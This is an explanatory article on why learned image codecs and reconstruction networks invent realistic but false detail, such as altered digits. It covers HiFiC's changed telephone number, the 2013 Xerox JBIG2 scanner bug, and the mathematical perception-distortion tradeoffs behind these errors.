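# Invented detail in learned image compression and reconstruction: why networks produce false digits, licence plates and faces

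## What is invented detail, and how does it differ from ordinary image damage?

Invented detail, which much of the research literature calls hallucination, is realistic and meaningful content in a reconstructed image that is absent from the true scene and that the recorded data do not justify. It can arise whenever a program has to produce a full picture from incomplete data, for example when it opens a heavily compressed photograph. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) used HiFiC, an experimental program that relies on trained neural networks, to compress a photograph from DIV2K, a public set of test images. The photograph shows what looks like a telephone number, 2264-7668. When they opened the compressed version, the number was still sharp and easy to read, but it had become 2254-7664, with a 6 changed to a 5 and an 8 changed to a 4. Google's text-recognition software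 read the same wrong digits that human observers did.

For comparison, they also saved the photograph as a JPEG at almost the same file size (158 kB, against 159 kB for HiFiC and 4.1 MB for the original). The JPEG digits were visibly damaged and hard to read, so a careful reader would know not to rely on the number. The HiFiC digits show no such damage, and someone who has never seen the original has no reason to doubt that the number is 2254-7664.

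There is some evidence that people do use visible damage in this way. For *When the Codec Hallucinates* (2026), Hofer and Böhme showed 115 participants pairs of pictures, an original beside a processed copy, and asked what had probably caused any difference they saw. Participants answered on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly". When a neural network had changed the meaning of the copy, the average answer moved about one point towards deliberate editing and 0.7 points away from uncontrollable distortion. JPEG copies had the opposite effect, moving answers 1.1 points away from editing and 0.8 towards distortion. The participants were computer science undergraduates and the researchers picked the pictures by hand, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people or images. The experiment also measured how people explain a change once they have seen it, and in ordinary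 use there is usually no original to compare with the copy.

### Damage from fixed formulas

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel usually holds three 8-bit numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 24 bits per pixel. Lossless compression shrinks the file without changing any of these numbers. It reduced the DIV2K photograph to 11.90 bits per pixel (bpp), which is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. Lossy compression makes the file much smaller by permanently discarding data. The HiFiC and JPEG versions both took 0.46 bpp. A program that compresses images is called a codec, and it has an encoder that turns the image into a small file and a decoder that turns the file back into an image.

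*The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics* (Hofer, 2026) describes how JPEG loses detail. The encoder separates brightness from colour, divides the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns, which range from a flat tone to very fine ripples. These steps lose almost nothing. Most of the loss comes from the next step, quantization, in which the encoder divides each weight by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer. If the number is 20, a weight of 37 is stored as 2, which the decoder turns back into 40. A weight of 7 is stored as 0, so its pattern disappears from the block. The table has its largest numbers for fine patterns, because human eyes are less sensitive to them.

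These steps produce the familiar flaws of a bad JPEG. The encoder rounds each block separately, so at low quality neighbouring blocks no longer match where they meet and a grid of squares appears (blocking). A sharp edge, such as the stroke of a printed digit, needs many fine patterns to describe it, and without them the remaining patterns show up as faint ripples beside the edge (ringing). Where the fine patterns are missing, the picture is also blurred. A viewer can still mistake a smeared 8 for a 6, but the smear is visible.

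Classical upscaling, which produces more pixels than the camera recorded, also works by fixed formula. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each recorded pixel several times, which, as Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* points out, produces big square blocks. Bilinear enlargement takes a weighted average of the four nearest recorded pixels, so a point halfway between a brightness of 100 and a brightness of 200 gets 150. Bicubic enlargement fits smooth curves through a neighbourhood of sixteen pixels, which gives somewhat crisper edges but adds slight halos. None of the three uses any information about what digits or faces look like. They spread the recorded values over a larger area, so a number plate that was a grey smudge at 20 pixels wide becomes a larger grey smudge at 200. In the experiment with 115 participants, the researchers enlarged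 some small crops by nearest neighbour. For the smallest crops, participants markedly favoured distortion as the explanation, apparently because they could see the individual pixels.

### One equation for three problems

Opening a compressed file, enlarging a small picture and computing an image from a medical scanner's readings look like different jobs, but they have the same mathematical form. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write it as

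y = f(x) + e

Here x is the true image, y is the recorded data, f is the forward model (the process that turns x into y), and e is noise. A decoder, in this broad sense, is any program that receives y and returns an estimate of x.

| Task | True image x | What f does | What e stands for | Recorded data y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decompression | The photograph before compression | Turns pixels into coefficients | Rounding error | The rounded coefficients in the file |
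| Upscaling | The picture at full resolution | Blurs and shrinks it | Camera noise | The small picture |
| Fast MRI scan | A slice through the body | Takes only some of the measurements | Measurement noise | The scanner's readings |

The first row needs a comment, since rounding is not noise in the everyday sense. It is perfectly repeatable. The equation still holds because e only has to stay within a known limit, and a rounding error never exceeds half a rounding step. (The developers of HiFiC rely on a similar substitution. When they train the part of the codec that estimates file size, they replace rounding with random noise between −½ and ½.)

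In all three rows, f discards information. If a program shrinks a picture by averaging pairs of pixels, a pair with brightness 100 and 200 becomes a single value of 150, and so does a pair with 140 and 160. Nobody can tell from 150 alone which pair was there. The decoder still has to output two definite pixels, so it must choose them using something other than the data.

### Where a trained decoder gets its detail

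A prior is the set of assumptions about images built into a decoder before it receives the data. Bilinear enlargement has a very weak prior, roughly that brightness changes smoothly. A neural network acquires a much richer one from its training set, the example images that its developers use to adjust its internal numbers. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues trained HiFiC (*High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, 2020) on a large set of high-resolution photographs from the internet, cut into squares of 256×256 pixels, and used the DIV2K dataset only for testing. A network trained in this way learns how hair, brickwork and printed characters usually look.

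What it learns to do with this knowledge depends on the loss function, a formula that scores each output during training. Training adjusts the network to make the score as low as possible. For a neural codec, one whose encoder and decoder are both trained networks, the basic loss has two terms, the number of bits in the file and the distortion, meaning the difference between the original and the output. HiFiC has a third. In simplified notation its loss is

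λ·r(y) + d(x, x′) − β·log D(x′, y)

where r(y) is the file size, x′ is the output image and d(x, x′) is the distortion. The weights λ and β set how much the first and last terms count. Distortion here combines the squared difference between pixels with a measure of how similar two images look to another trained network.

The last term makes HiFiC a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator, which in HiFiC is the decoder, produces images. The discriminator, D in the formula, receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph rather than a generated one. The generator's loss falls as that probability rises, so training pushes it towards images that look real. An image can look real without being correct. Mentzer and colleagues observe that if the discriminator did not receive y and the distortion term were ignored,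 the generator could score well with a natural image unrelated to the input. HiFiC avoids that extreme because its discriminator does receive y and because d ties the output to the original, but two wrong digits in a large photograph add very little to d.

A diffusion model produces realistic images differently. Its developers add random noise to training images and train a network to remove it a little at a time. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeats the removal step many times. When the model serves as a decoder, each step must also take y into account. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, split such a step into two updates, one that follows the prior and one that brings the result closer to the data. They trace invented content to the first update, in areas of the picture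 that the data hardly constrain.

Generative codecs can produce smaller files that people still judge more faithful. In a user study by Mentzer and colleagues, 14 participants compared compressed pictures and chose the one that looked closer to the original. They preferred HiFiC at 0.237 bpp to BPG, a strong conventional codec, at 0.504 bpp, more than twice the bitrate. The researchers warn, however, that the generator can in theory produce images very different from the input, and they advise against using HiFiC for medical images or important documents.

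### Drawing the boundary

Jin and colleagues call invented detail hallucination, and they use the word only for content that the reconstruction procedure introduces or strongly amplifies, that looks like meaningful structure, and that differs from the true image in a way the measurements do not support. Blur does not count because it removes structure without putting anything believable in its place, and neither does random noise, which has no apparent meaning. Slightly wrong pixel values, or grass with the wrong blades, usually do not count either.

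Iagaru and colleagues define this mathematically. Let x be the true image and x_det a detail that is not in it. A decoder hallucinates the detail, at a size η, if x + x_det is a realistic image and the decoder's output, given data recorded from x, lies within a distance η of x + x_det and at least η away from x. (The full definition requires this across a range of noise values, and an exact match with x + x_det at one of them.) In the telephone example, x_det is the small pattern of lighter and darker pixels that turns 2264-7668 into 2254-7664. Because x_det can subtract as well as add, the definition also covers missing details, such as a church tower losing its cross, provided that the tower looks realistic without it.

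Distance is hard to measure usefully because common measures average the error over the whole image. The crop with the telephone number is only 0.41% of the photograph, so errors there have little effect on the average. Iagaru and colleagues therefore recommend measuring within small regions, but they concede that no single threshold will perfectly separate true details from false ones.

Hofer and Böhme define a miscompression as a change in the meaning of an image detail caused by compression and decompression. Their test relies on human judgement rather than a threshold, and asks whether an observer would describe that part of the picture in different words before and after. Deliberate editing would pass the same test, so the two cannot be told apart from the pixels alone. A miscompression differs in that nobody chose the change and usually nobody knows about it. The terminology is not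 settled, and Hofer's dissertation counts any processing that alters meaning as manipulation, whether or not anyone intended it.

In June 2026 Jin and colleagues further divided hallucinations into two types. Type I hallucinations are artefacts that a viewer can often recognise from the output alone, such as distorted or unstable structures. Type II hallucinations are details that look reasonable in isolation but conflict with the true image, so a viewer can detect them only by comparing the output with the original. The false telephone number is Type II. HiFiC also makes more visible errors. It sometimes makes very small text look like another script, which would make most readers suspicious. Hofer and Böhme found that CDC, a codec with a diffusion model as its decoder, was more likely to wreck text visibly, which they regard as the safer failure.

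For a later dataset of such errors, described in *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (2025), Hofer and Böhme gave their labellers a decision tree that leans towards Type II. The labellers first asked whether an area had visibly changed from the original and whether the change affected the picture's meaning. If so, they asked whether anything in the compressed picture would alert a viewer. If nothing would, they marked the error. For example, one museum visitor's bag had changed from purple to blue in an otherwise clean picture, and nothing hinted at purple. If there was a hint, they marked the error only when the visible damage around the change would not have led a viewer to expect it.

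Even with these definitions, what counts as invented detail depends on what the image is for. Iagaru and colleagues note that a feature can be unacceptable for quantitative analysis and still be useful for a diagnosis. In the study with 115 participants, one neural codec made open window shades look closed. Only 64% of the viewers noticed any difference, and few of them thought it could cause a misunderstanding, but the researchers note that experts who inspect buildings for construction faults might have answered very differently. Judgments also differ between fields. *Implications of Neural Compression to Scientific Images* (2025) reports that neural codecs preserved the meaning of scientific images better than JPEG did at similar file sizes. In *Polished pixels*, Bergmann, Moussa and Rieß (2026) warn that the same kind of compression may produce attractive pictures of questionable value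 for identifying people.

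## How did an office scanner change digits without a neural network?

In July 2013 a company used a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that prints, copies and scans, to scan and print a construction plan that gave each room's floor area in a small box. On the printout one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and a much larger room next to it as 14. The computer scientist David Kriesel compared several scans with the original plan and found wrong areas in three places, as he describes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* gives the correct figures as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. One machine turned 14.13 into 17.42, according to The Independent, and another turned 21.11 into 14.13. Both false values were the true areas of other rooms on the same plan.

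Kriesel had switched off optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into searchable text and sometimes misreads digits, so the scanner should have saved a plain image. He could not inspect the machine's software, and at first he allowed that OCR might be interfering anyway. A second document made a different cause more likely. In a cost table scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, and readers of his blog then spotted a 60 that had become an 80. The 85 was noticed only because the figures in such tables usually rise from one row to the next. Its first digit had the dent in the left side that a printed 8 has and a 6 lacks, so it was not a 6 with a few damaged pixels. Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it. Many more sixes came out as eights, while others nearby stayed correct.

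Enlarging one of these scans gave the best evidence that the machine was copying pieces of the page from one place to another. Kriesel's test page had already been printed and scanned and carried small random flaws, so no two printed copies of a digit should have scanned identically. Kriesel reported in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* that some groups of digits nevertheless matched pixel for pixel, while other groups showed the slight differences he expected.

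### How JBIG2 stores a page

Several readers had already suggested to Kriesel that JBIG2 was the cause, and Xerox confirmed it on 6 August. JBIG2 is a standard for compressing images that contain only black and white pixels, and it is common in PDF files. Its central idea is to store each shape on a page once, since text repeats the same few shapes many times. Bell Laboratories had published the method thirty years earlier, in *Coding of Two-Level Pictures by Pattern Matching and Substitution* (1983). While the standard was still a draft, *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard* put lossless compression at up to three times that of existing standards and lossy compression at up to eight times, with "imperceptible loss of quality".

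The standard fixes how a decoder must read a JBIG2 file but leaves manufacturers free to design their own encoders. An amendment on encoding, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2004), describes the usual procedure:

1. The encoder finds each group of connected black pixels, usually one printed character, and cuts it out as a small bitmap.
2. It looks for candidates in a dictionary of bitmaps that it has already taken from the same document, skipping any whose width or height is too different.
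3. It lines up the new bitmap with a candidate and counts the pixels that differ.
4. If the count is below a preset threshold, the encoder treats the two as the same symbol. It discards the new bitmap and stores only a pointer to the old one, with a position on the page. If nothing in the dictionary is close enough, it adds the new bitmap as another symbol.

The decoder then pastes the stored symbols into their positions. A digit 12 pixels wide and 21 high takes 252 bits before compression, while a pointer into a dictionary of 256 symbols takes 8 bits plus the position.

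This version is called pattern matching and substitution, and it is lossy. In a related method, soft pattern matching, the encoder also stores the difference between the new bitmap and the old one so the decoder can correct the copy. Kriesel concluded that Xerox seems to have left out that correction.

### A 6 and an 8 on a coarse grid

The bitmaps below are a simplified example, five pixels wide and seven high. The third grid marks the pixels where the two digits differ.

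```
    6            8        difference

. # # # .    . # # # .    . . . . .
# . . . .    # . . . #    . . . . #
# . . . .    # . . . #    . . . . #
# # # # .    . # # # .    # . . . .
# . . . #    # . . . #    . . . . .
# . . . #    # . . . #    . . . . .
. # # # .    . # # # .    . . . . .
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in only 3 of their 35 pixels. If the encoder accepts any match with fewer than 4 differing pixels and already has the 8 in its dictionary when it reaches the 6, it stores a pointer to the 8. The decoder then draws a clean 8 where the 6 was. If the 6 came first, a later 8 could turn into a 6 in the same way.

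A stricter threshold would distinguish these two digits, but it would also make the dictionary less useful. Dust and uneven ink can easily change three pixels along the edge of a digit, so a second printed 6 may differ from the first 6 by as much as the 8 does. In that case, no threshold on this count can accept the second 6 and reject the 8.

Doubling the resolution makes 6 and 8 easier to tell apart. The grid now has 140 pixels, and the two digits differ in 12 of them, four times as many as before. Edge noise roughly doubles, from 3 pixels to about 6, because the outline is only twice as long in pixels. A threshold of 8 therefore separates noise from a real difference. In a real scan, a digit in 7-point Arial is about 14 pixels high at 200 dots per inch (dpi) and 21 at 300 dpi.

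Encoders can also compare shapes more carefully by giving more weight to differing pixels that lie together, as ISO/IEC recommend, because noise tends to scatter. If each differing pixel scores one point, plus one for each differing pixel directly beside, above or below it, the 6 and the 8 on the small grid score 5, while three scattered noise pixels still score 3. In the same amendment, ISO/IEC call for at least 300 dpi, partly to reduce matching errors, and list another test for reducing what they call substitution errors. Engineers knew about this kind of mistake and had published ways to limit it nine years before Kriesel found it in an office.

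Mistaking one digit for another does not fully explain the errors in the construction plan. To turn 14.13 into 17.42 digit by digit, the machine would have had to mistake a 4 for a 7, a 1 for a 4 and a 3 for a 2 in the same label. In *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause*, Kriesel proposed that when print is small, one patch could contain a whole character or a block of characters. After examining the later scans, he and Xerox's imaging specialist Francis Tse agreed that entire numbers seemed to have moved. Noise may explain why a WorkCentre 7556 made different mistakes on each of three runs, since a slight change in a scan can change whether two patches meet the threshold for a match.

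### What Xerox said about its settings

Kriesel told Xerox about the fault on 25 July 2013. The support staff he dealt with had never heard of it, but they reproduced it on their own machines. After a week without a solution, he published his findings, and the post spread around the world within a day.

The machines offered three quality settings, "normal", "higher" and "highest", of which "normal" compressed the most. In Xerox's first statement, on 6 August, Tse blamed a combination of compression level and resolution, and recommended the factory default, "higher". He also noted that the machine's web interface showed a warning about possible "character substitution errors" beside the "normal" option. According to Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, Tse and Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, told him the same day that substitution in "normal" mode was a known trade-off for small files,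 and that the other two modes used a different kind of compression. Neither could explain why the support staff did not know this.

The next day Dastin, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, assured customers that they would not see substituted characters at the factory settings. One customer replied that two other models still substituted characters at the default setting, and even at "highest". Xerox examined the images and said it was confident this was a different problem. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the fault on a WorkCentre 7545 at "higher" and 300 dpi, and he gave Tse the exact settings and the test page before publishing. Xerox then saw the same errors on its own machines. Two days later Kriesel reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* that every mode produced false digits. The three files were 21, 34 and 67 KB, so the settings were changing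 the compression, but even the largest file contained wrong numbers.

That evening Dastin acknowledged a software bug. He said that the two higher settings made substitution much less likely but did not rule it out, and he linked the problem to "stress documents", meaning pages that had small type, were hard to read or had already been scanned several times. In a revised set of questions and answers, Xerox (2013) called substitution "unlikely" for normal office documents at the default settings. Neither statement gave a rate. Kriesel's test page fit Xerox's description because it had small type and had already been scanned, so his results cannot show how often an ordinary letter came out wrong. But he objected that the altered digits had been perfectly readable on paper. Small type is also common on plans and in tables of figures.

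Xerox first planned a patch that would disable only the strongest compression, but the version Kriesel tested on 19 August removed pattern matching from all three modes. He found no more false digits on his test pages, though he added that this was no guarantee. Files became slightly larger, and text looked poor at low resolution with strong compression. *Xerox patch pretested* notes that a reader could at least be sure that a badly drawn digit came from the right place on the original. Kriesel had seen a similar trade-off earlier, when he raised the quality setting on a WorkCentre 7535. *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* reports that substitutions fell sharply but some characters became unreadable, so users could see that something was wrong and scan the page again.

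### How many machines, and what archives did

Xerox told the BBC that 14 models were affected, according to The Register (2013), which also reported the first patches on 22 August. The company's list has 14 entries, but most cover a whole product family, such as "WorkCentre 75XX", so more than 14 individual models were affected. The bug was eight years old by then, and Dastin told Kriesel that it might affect hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox sold through many dealers and had no central list of customers, so nobody could tell how many machines had received the patch. The fault affected only scans saved as digital files, including those sent by email or internet fax. Direct photocopies and traditional faxes were safe because they did not use JBIG2.

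Updating a scanner's software did not correct the files it had already made. Kriesel argued that if a file contains a reused image patch, nobody can prove from the file alone which character was on the paper, even if the character shown is correct. By his account of their call, Tse agreed. This matters most when an organisation scans its paper records and then destroys them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a guideline for that practice, and it banned pattern matching and substitution, along with soft pattern matching, from 16 March 2015. *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (Johnson, 2015) describes the ban as mandatory for German federal agencies and mentions a similar requirement from KOST, the Swiss coordinating agency for preserving electronic records.

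A later version of the guideline, BSI (2017), prohibits "symbol coding" as a whole. According to the guideline, even a correctly built encoder without the Xerox bug cannot provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original in content and appearance. The guideline still accepts lossy compression in principle and does not prohibit JBIG2 files made without symbol coding, so Kriesel's summary that the agency banned JBIG2 for archiving is too broad.

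### Comparison with a neural codec

For a reader, the false room areas and the false telephone number produced by HiFiC are the same kind of error. Both are miscompressions in Hofer and Böhme's sense, and in both cases a program replaced an uncertain mark with a clean pattern that it already had in some form. Xerox's encoder built its dictionary of patterns only from the document being scanned, so it could print a false 8 only if it had found an 8 elsewhere in the same scan. HiFiC drew on its training photographs instead, and put a 5 into a telephone number that contained no 5.

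The errors also arise at different stages. The scanner's encoder had the original 6 in memory, often perfectly legible, but replaced it with a pointer. Its decoder then drew exactly what the file specified. HiFiC's decoder, by contrast, has to supply detail that the file does not specify.

A JBIG2 file also records every reuse of a symbol. One of Kriesel's readers used this record to build an interactive page that highlights all copies of a digit in red when the user points at it. If the paper original still exists, the record shows which digits to check against it, though not which ones are wrong. HiFiC's files contain no such record. Its users also cannot switch off the learned patterns the way Xerox switched off pattern matching, because the same network weights produce both the false digits and the rest of the picture.

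## Why does a trained network fill gaps with believable falsehoods?

The null space, or kernel, of a forward model is the set of changes to a picture that leave the recorded data the same, so it describes exactly what information the model discards. In the earlier example of averaging pairs of pixels, making the left pixel of a pair 10 units brighter and the right one 10 units darker does not change the small picture. The null space is often very large. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height replaces each block of 16 pixels with one number, so 15 of the 16 independent ways to change the block have no effect on the result.

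Noise and rounding add to the ambiguity. A difference between two images is practically undetectable if its effect on the recorded data is smaller than the noise. In the JPEG example with a rounding step of 20, every weight between 30 and 50 is stored as 2.

Most images that fit a given record don't look like photographs, because randomly brightening and darkening pixels within the null space produces grain. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023), in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, therefore work with a smaller collection, the feasible set. It contains only images that belong to a chosen class (realistic images, in the case of a photograph) and that could have produced the data under some permitted noise.

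A learned prior has two effects here. It excludes the grain, which is a real gain in accuracy, and it is why a good network can often make text legible that bilinear enlargement leaves as a smear. But if two realistic images remain, the data fit both, and the decoder's choice between them also has to come from the prior. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The probability of an image x given the data y is proportional to how well x explains y, p(y | x), multiplied by how common x is, p(x). When two images explain the data equally well, the more common one is more probable.

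### One smudge, two digits

Suppose a smudged character in a small picture could be a 6 or an 8, either digit would have left exactly this smudge, and 6s are one and a half times as common as 8s in such pictures. The character is then a 6 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. Let D be the distance between the clean pictures of the 6 and the 8 (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). A decoder given all this information still has to output one picture.

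It could output the weighted average, a blend of 60% of the 6 and 40% of the 8. This blend lies 0.4D from the 6 and 0.6D from the 8, so its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16D² + 0.4 × 0.36D² = 0.24D². The blend looks blurred, with a faint grey stroke where the 8 has ink and the 6 does not.

The network could always output the likelier digit, 6. The error is then zero when the character was a 6 and D² when it was an 8, so the average error is 0.40D².

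Or it could draw a digit at random, choosing the 6 with probability 0.6. The draw is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the expected squared error is 0.48D², twice the average's.

| Output | Expected squared error | How often the digit is wrong | Appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 0.24D² | Shows no definite digit | Blurred |
| Always the 6 | 0.40D² | 40% | Sharp |
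| Digit drawn by its probability | 0.48D² | 48% | Sharp |

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, ran a larger version of this comparison with real handwriting. They assembled pictures from 100 small tiles, each picked at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank tiles. They then added heavy noise and restored the pictures with two rules, each optimal by a different criterion. Averaging over all possible explanations gave blurry digits. Choosing the single most probable tile gave crisp digits, but more of the picture came out blank as the noise increased. This happened because all blank tiles are identical while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so a blank is thousands of times as probable as any one particular digit, even though ten tiles in eleven contain a digit. The second rule erased most of the writing, even though picking the likeliest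 image sounds cautious, and the definition of invented detail includes such false absences.

### What training rewards

During training, a network meets many smudges like this one. In about 60% of cases the original is a 6 and in the rest an 8, and the network has to give all of them the same output if the smudges are identical. Suppose it mixes the two digits, with a share w of the 8. Its average squared error is

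0.6·w²D² + 0.4·(1 − w)²D²

which is lowest at w = 0.4. A network trained on squared error alone therefore learns to output the blur.

An adversarial loss can favour a sharp digit over a blur. Real photographs do not contain a 6 and an 8 laid over each other, so the discriminator soon learns to recognise the mixture as artificial. Suppose, for simplicity, that this adds a fixed penalty q to the blurred output and nothing to a clean digit. The expected loss is then 0.24D² + q for the blur and 0.40D² for the 6. Once q exceeds 0.16D², the 6 has the lower loss, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. For small print D² is tiny, so a small q is enough.

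Perceptual losses, such as the trained-network comparison in HiFiC's distortion term, often penalise a smear too, because it lacks the clean edges of either digit. Both kinds of loss make the network produce one digit without adding any information about which digit was in the scene.

Diffusion models complicate this account a little. Developers usually train the noise-removing network with squared error, so it would return something close to the blur if it had to turn heavy noise into a finished picture in a single step. The program avoids this by taking many small steps. Its random starting noise tips the first steps slightly towards one digit, each later step starts from a picture that looks a little more like that digit, and the result is sharp. An ideal diffusion decoder would end at the 6 in 60% of its runs.

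Jin and colleagues describe each step as a prior update and a data update, but this split does not help to choose the right digit. The 6 and the 8 fit the smudge equally well, so the data update does not push one finished digit towards the other. The prior update and the random noise determine which digit appears.

### The price of looking real

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between the blur and the sharp digits also arises with measures of error other than squared error. They distinguish two properties that people often confuse when they call a restored picture good. Distortion is the difference between each output and its own original, by any chosen measure. Perceptual quality is how close the statistical distribution of the outputs as a group is to that of real images.

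They connect perceptual quality to a test. A judge sees pictures, half of them real and half from the decoder, without the originals, and has to say which are which. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

½ + ½·d_TV

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If every scene in the test has the 6-or-8 smudge, the judge catches the blurred average every time. Against the decoder that always outputs a 6, the judge can call every 8 real and every 6 artificial, and will be right 70% of the time. Against random drawing the judge does no better than a coin toss, because the decoder produces the same mixture of digits as the world does. In this example the output with the best perceptual quality also has the most wrong digits of the three.

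The tradeoff itself takes the form of a function. For each permitted level of distortion t,

P(t) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ t

Here X is the true image, X̂ the output, Δ the distortion measure and d the distance between their distributions. P(t) is the smallest d, and so the best perceptual quality, that any decoder can reach with distortion no greater than t. As t increases, P(t) falls or stays the same. Near the limit of what decoders can achieve, a designer can improve accuracy or realism only by making the other worse.

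*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) treats the theorem as a strong argument against the hope that a cleverer distortion measure could avoid the problem. For a particular task, though, a distortion measure can happen to produce perfectly realistic outputs. Blau and Michaeli give the example of a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus noise, where always choosing the likelier value reproduces the correct half-and-half mixture. They prove that, when the best estimator is unique, no measure keeps this property once the task changes slightly, for example with a different mix of signals.

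*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) summarises Blau and Michaeli's result that perfect perceptual quality, or realism, can be reached with a loss of at most 3 decibels (dB) of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard accuracy score based on squared error. A loss of 3 dB means that the squared error has doubled, since 10·log₁₀ 2 is about 3. The worked example shows why it doubles. The truth has a mean squared distance of 0.24D² from the average. A digit drawn at random has the same mean squared distance from the average and is independent of the truth, so the mean squared error between them is the sum, 0.48D². The same argument works for any set of images.

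A decoder can sometimes achieve perfect perceptual quality with less error than random drawing gives. Suppose two kinds of smudge are equally common, and one is a 6 with probability 0.6 while the other is an 8 with probability 0.6. If the decoder always outputs the likelier digit, half its outputs are 6s and half are 8s, which is the true mixture. A judge who sees only the outputs cannot distinguish them from real pictures, so the perceptual quality is perfect. The squared error is 0.40D², compared with 0.48D² for random drawing, though the digit is still wrong 40% of the time.

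Compression adds file size to the tradeoff. In upscaling the missing information is gone, but an encoder has the original and could store which digit it was. If the decoder already had a good picture of both candidates, this would take 0.97 bits on average. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, show that high perceptual quality generally requires either more bits or more distortion. Claude Shannon's classical function gives the smallest distortion achievable with a given number of bits. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) presents Blau and Michaeli's function as an extension of Shannon's that also limits how far the outputs may depart from the distribution of real images. If a designer fixes both a small file size and a realistic picture, only distortion can rise, and it can take the form of a wrong digit.

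### Uncertainty as well as error

Cohen and colleagues prove a related tradeoff between realism and uncertainty. They measure how widely a random quantity spreads by its entropy power. For a single quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this is simply the variance. For an image with d pixel values, they define the inherent uncertainty of a problem as

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) · exp((2/d) · h(X | Y))

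where h(X | Y) is the entropy of the true image X once the data Y are known. No decoder can reduce this number, since it depends only on the images and the forward model. They then apply the same measure to a decoder's error, X̂ − X. The uncertainty-perception function U(P) is the smallest entropy power of the error that any decoder can achieve while its outputs stay within a divergence P of the true distribution, where P = 0 means perfect realism.

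They are stricter about realism than Blau and Michaeli. They compare the two distributions separately for each possible y and then average the results, so a decoder that always turns one kind of smudge into a 6 and the other into an 8 no longer counts as perfect. To count as perfect, it would have to output both digits in the right proportions for each kind of smudge.

Their main theorem confines U(P) to a band:

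η(P) · N(X | Y) ≤ U(P) ≤ η(P) · N(X_G | Y)

X_G is a Gaussian variable with the same covariance as X, and the factor is η(P) = 2c − √((2c − 1)² − 1), with c = exp(2P/d). At P = 0, c is 1 and η is 2, so perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. As P grows, η falls towards 1.

Suppose the true value X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the recorded value Y is X plus Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. The best estimate of X is Y/2, and the true value scatters around it with variance 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty. A decoder that always returns Y/2 has an error of variance 0.5, but its outputs are unrealistically uniform because it returns a single value for each Y, while the true values vary. To match that variation, the decoder has to add random noise of variance 0.5, which doubles the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Adding noise of variance 0.25 instead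 makes the outputs closer to realistic and gives an error variance of 0.75.

For a fixed P, the penalty also grows with the number of dimensions, d. At a divergence of 1, η is 1.40 when d is 10 and 1.75 when d is 100. Cohen and colleagues infer that the tradeoff is more severe for large images. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the same total divergence spread over more pixels means a closer match at each one.

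The theorem assumes that the data do not determine the image and that the decoder gets information about the image only from those data. Cohen and colleagues derive this form of the factor for a measure called Rényi divergence of order ½, give a similar one for the Hellinger distance, and conjecture that the pattern holds for other measures. Entropy power is also informative only when the possible images vary continuously. If the smudge could only be one of two exact pictures, h(X | Y) would be minus infinity and the inherent uncertainty would be zero. The lower bound, which is twice that, would also be zero and would allow a decoder with no uncertainty, even though any decoder that names a digit is wrong at least 40% of the time. Real digits do vary continuously, such as in slant and stroke width, but entropy power treats that variation no differently from a change of digit. The theorem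 is therefore better evidence of a general tradeoff between realism and uncertainty than a measure of how many false digits to expect. In tests on filling in missing parts of pictures, Cohen and colleagues show examples where hallucination and distortion both increase with perceptual quality.

### How wrong can a single picture be?

The tradeoffs above concern averages. Other theoretical work covers the largest error a decoder can make, without using probabilities. That error depends on the diameter of the feasible set, which is the greatest distance between any two images in it. For the smudge, the diameter is D.

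Whatever single picture z a decoder outputs, its distances from the 6 and the 8 must add up to at least D, the distance between the two digits, because a detour through z cannot be shorter than the direct route. At least one of those distances is therefore D/2 or more, and if the true character is the digit at that distance, the decoder's error is at least D/2. The same argument applies to any two images in any feasible set, however the decoder works and however long it was trained. Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues prove the general version, in which the smallest achievable worst-case error lies between half the largest diameter of a feasible set and that full diameter.

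The decoder with the smallest worst-case error outputs the centre of the feasible set. For the smudge, this is an equal mixture of the two digits, so the output is again a blur. A decoder that always outputs a clean digit risks an error of D, twice the worst-case error of the blur. If the feasible set has many members, a realistic image may lie near the centre, and choosing it then increases the worst-case error by less.

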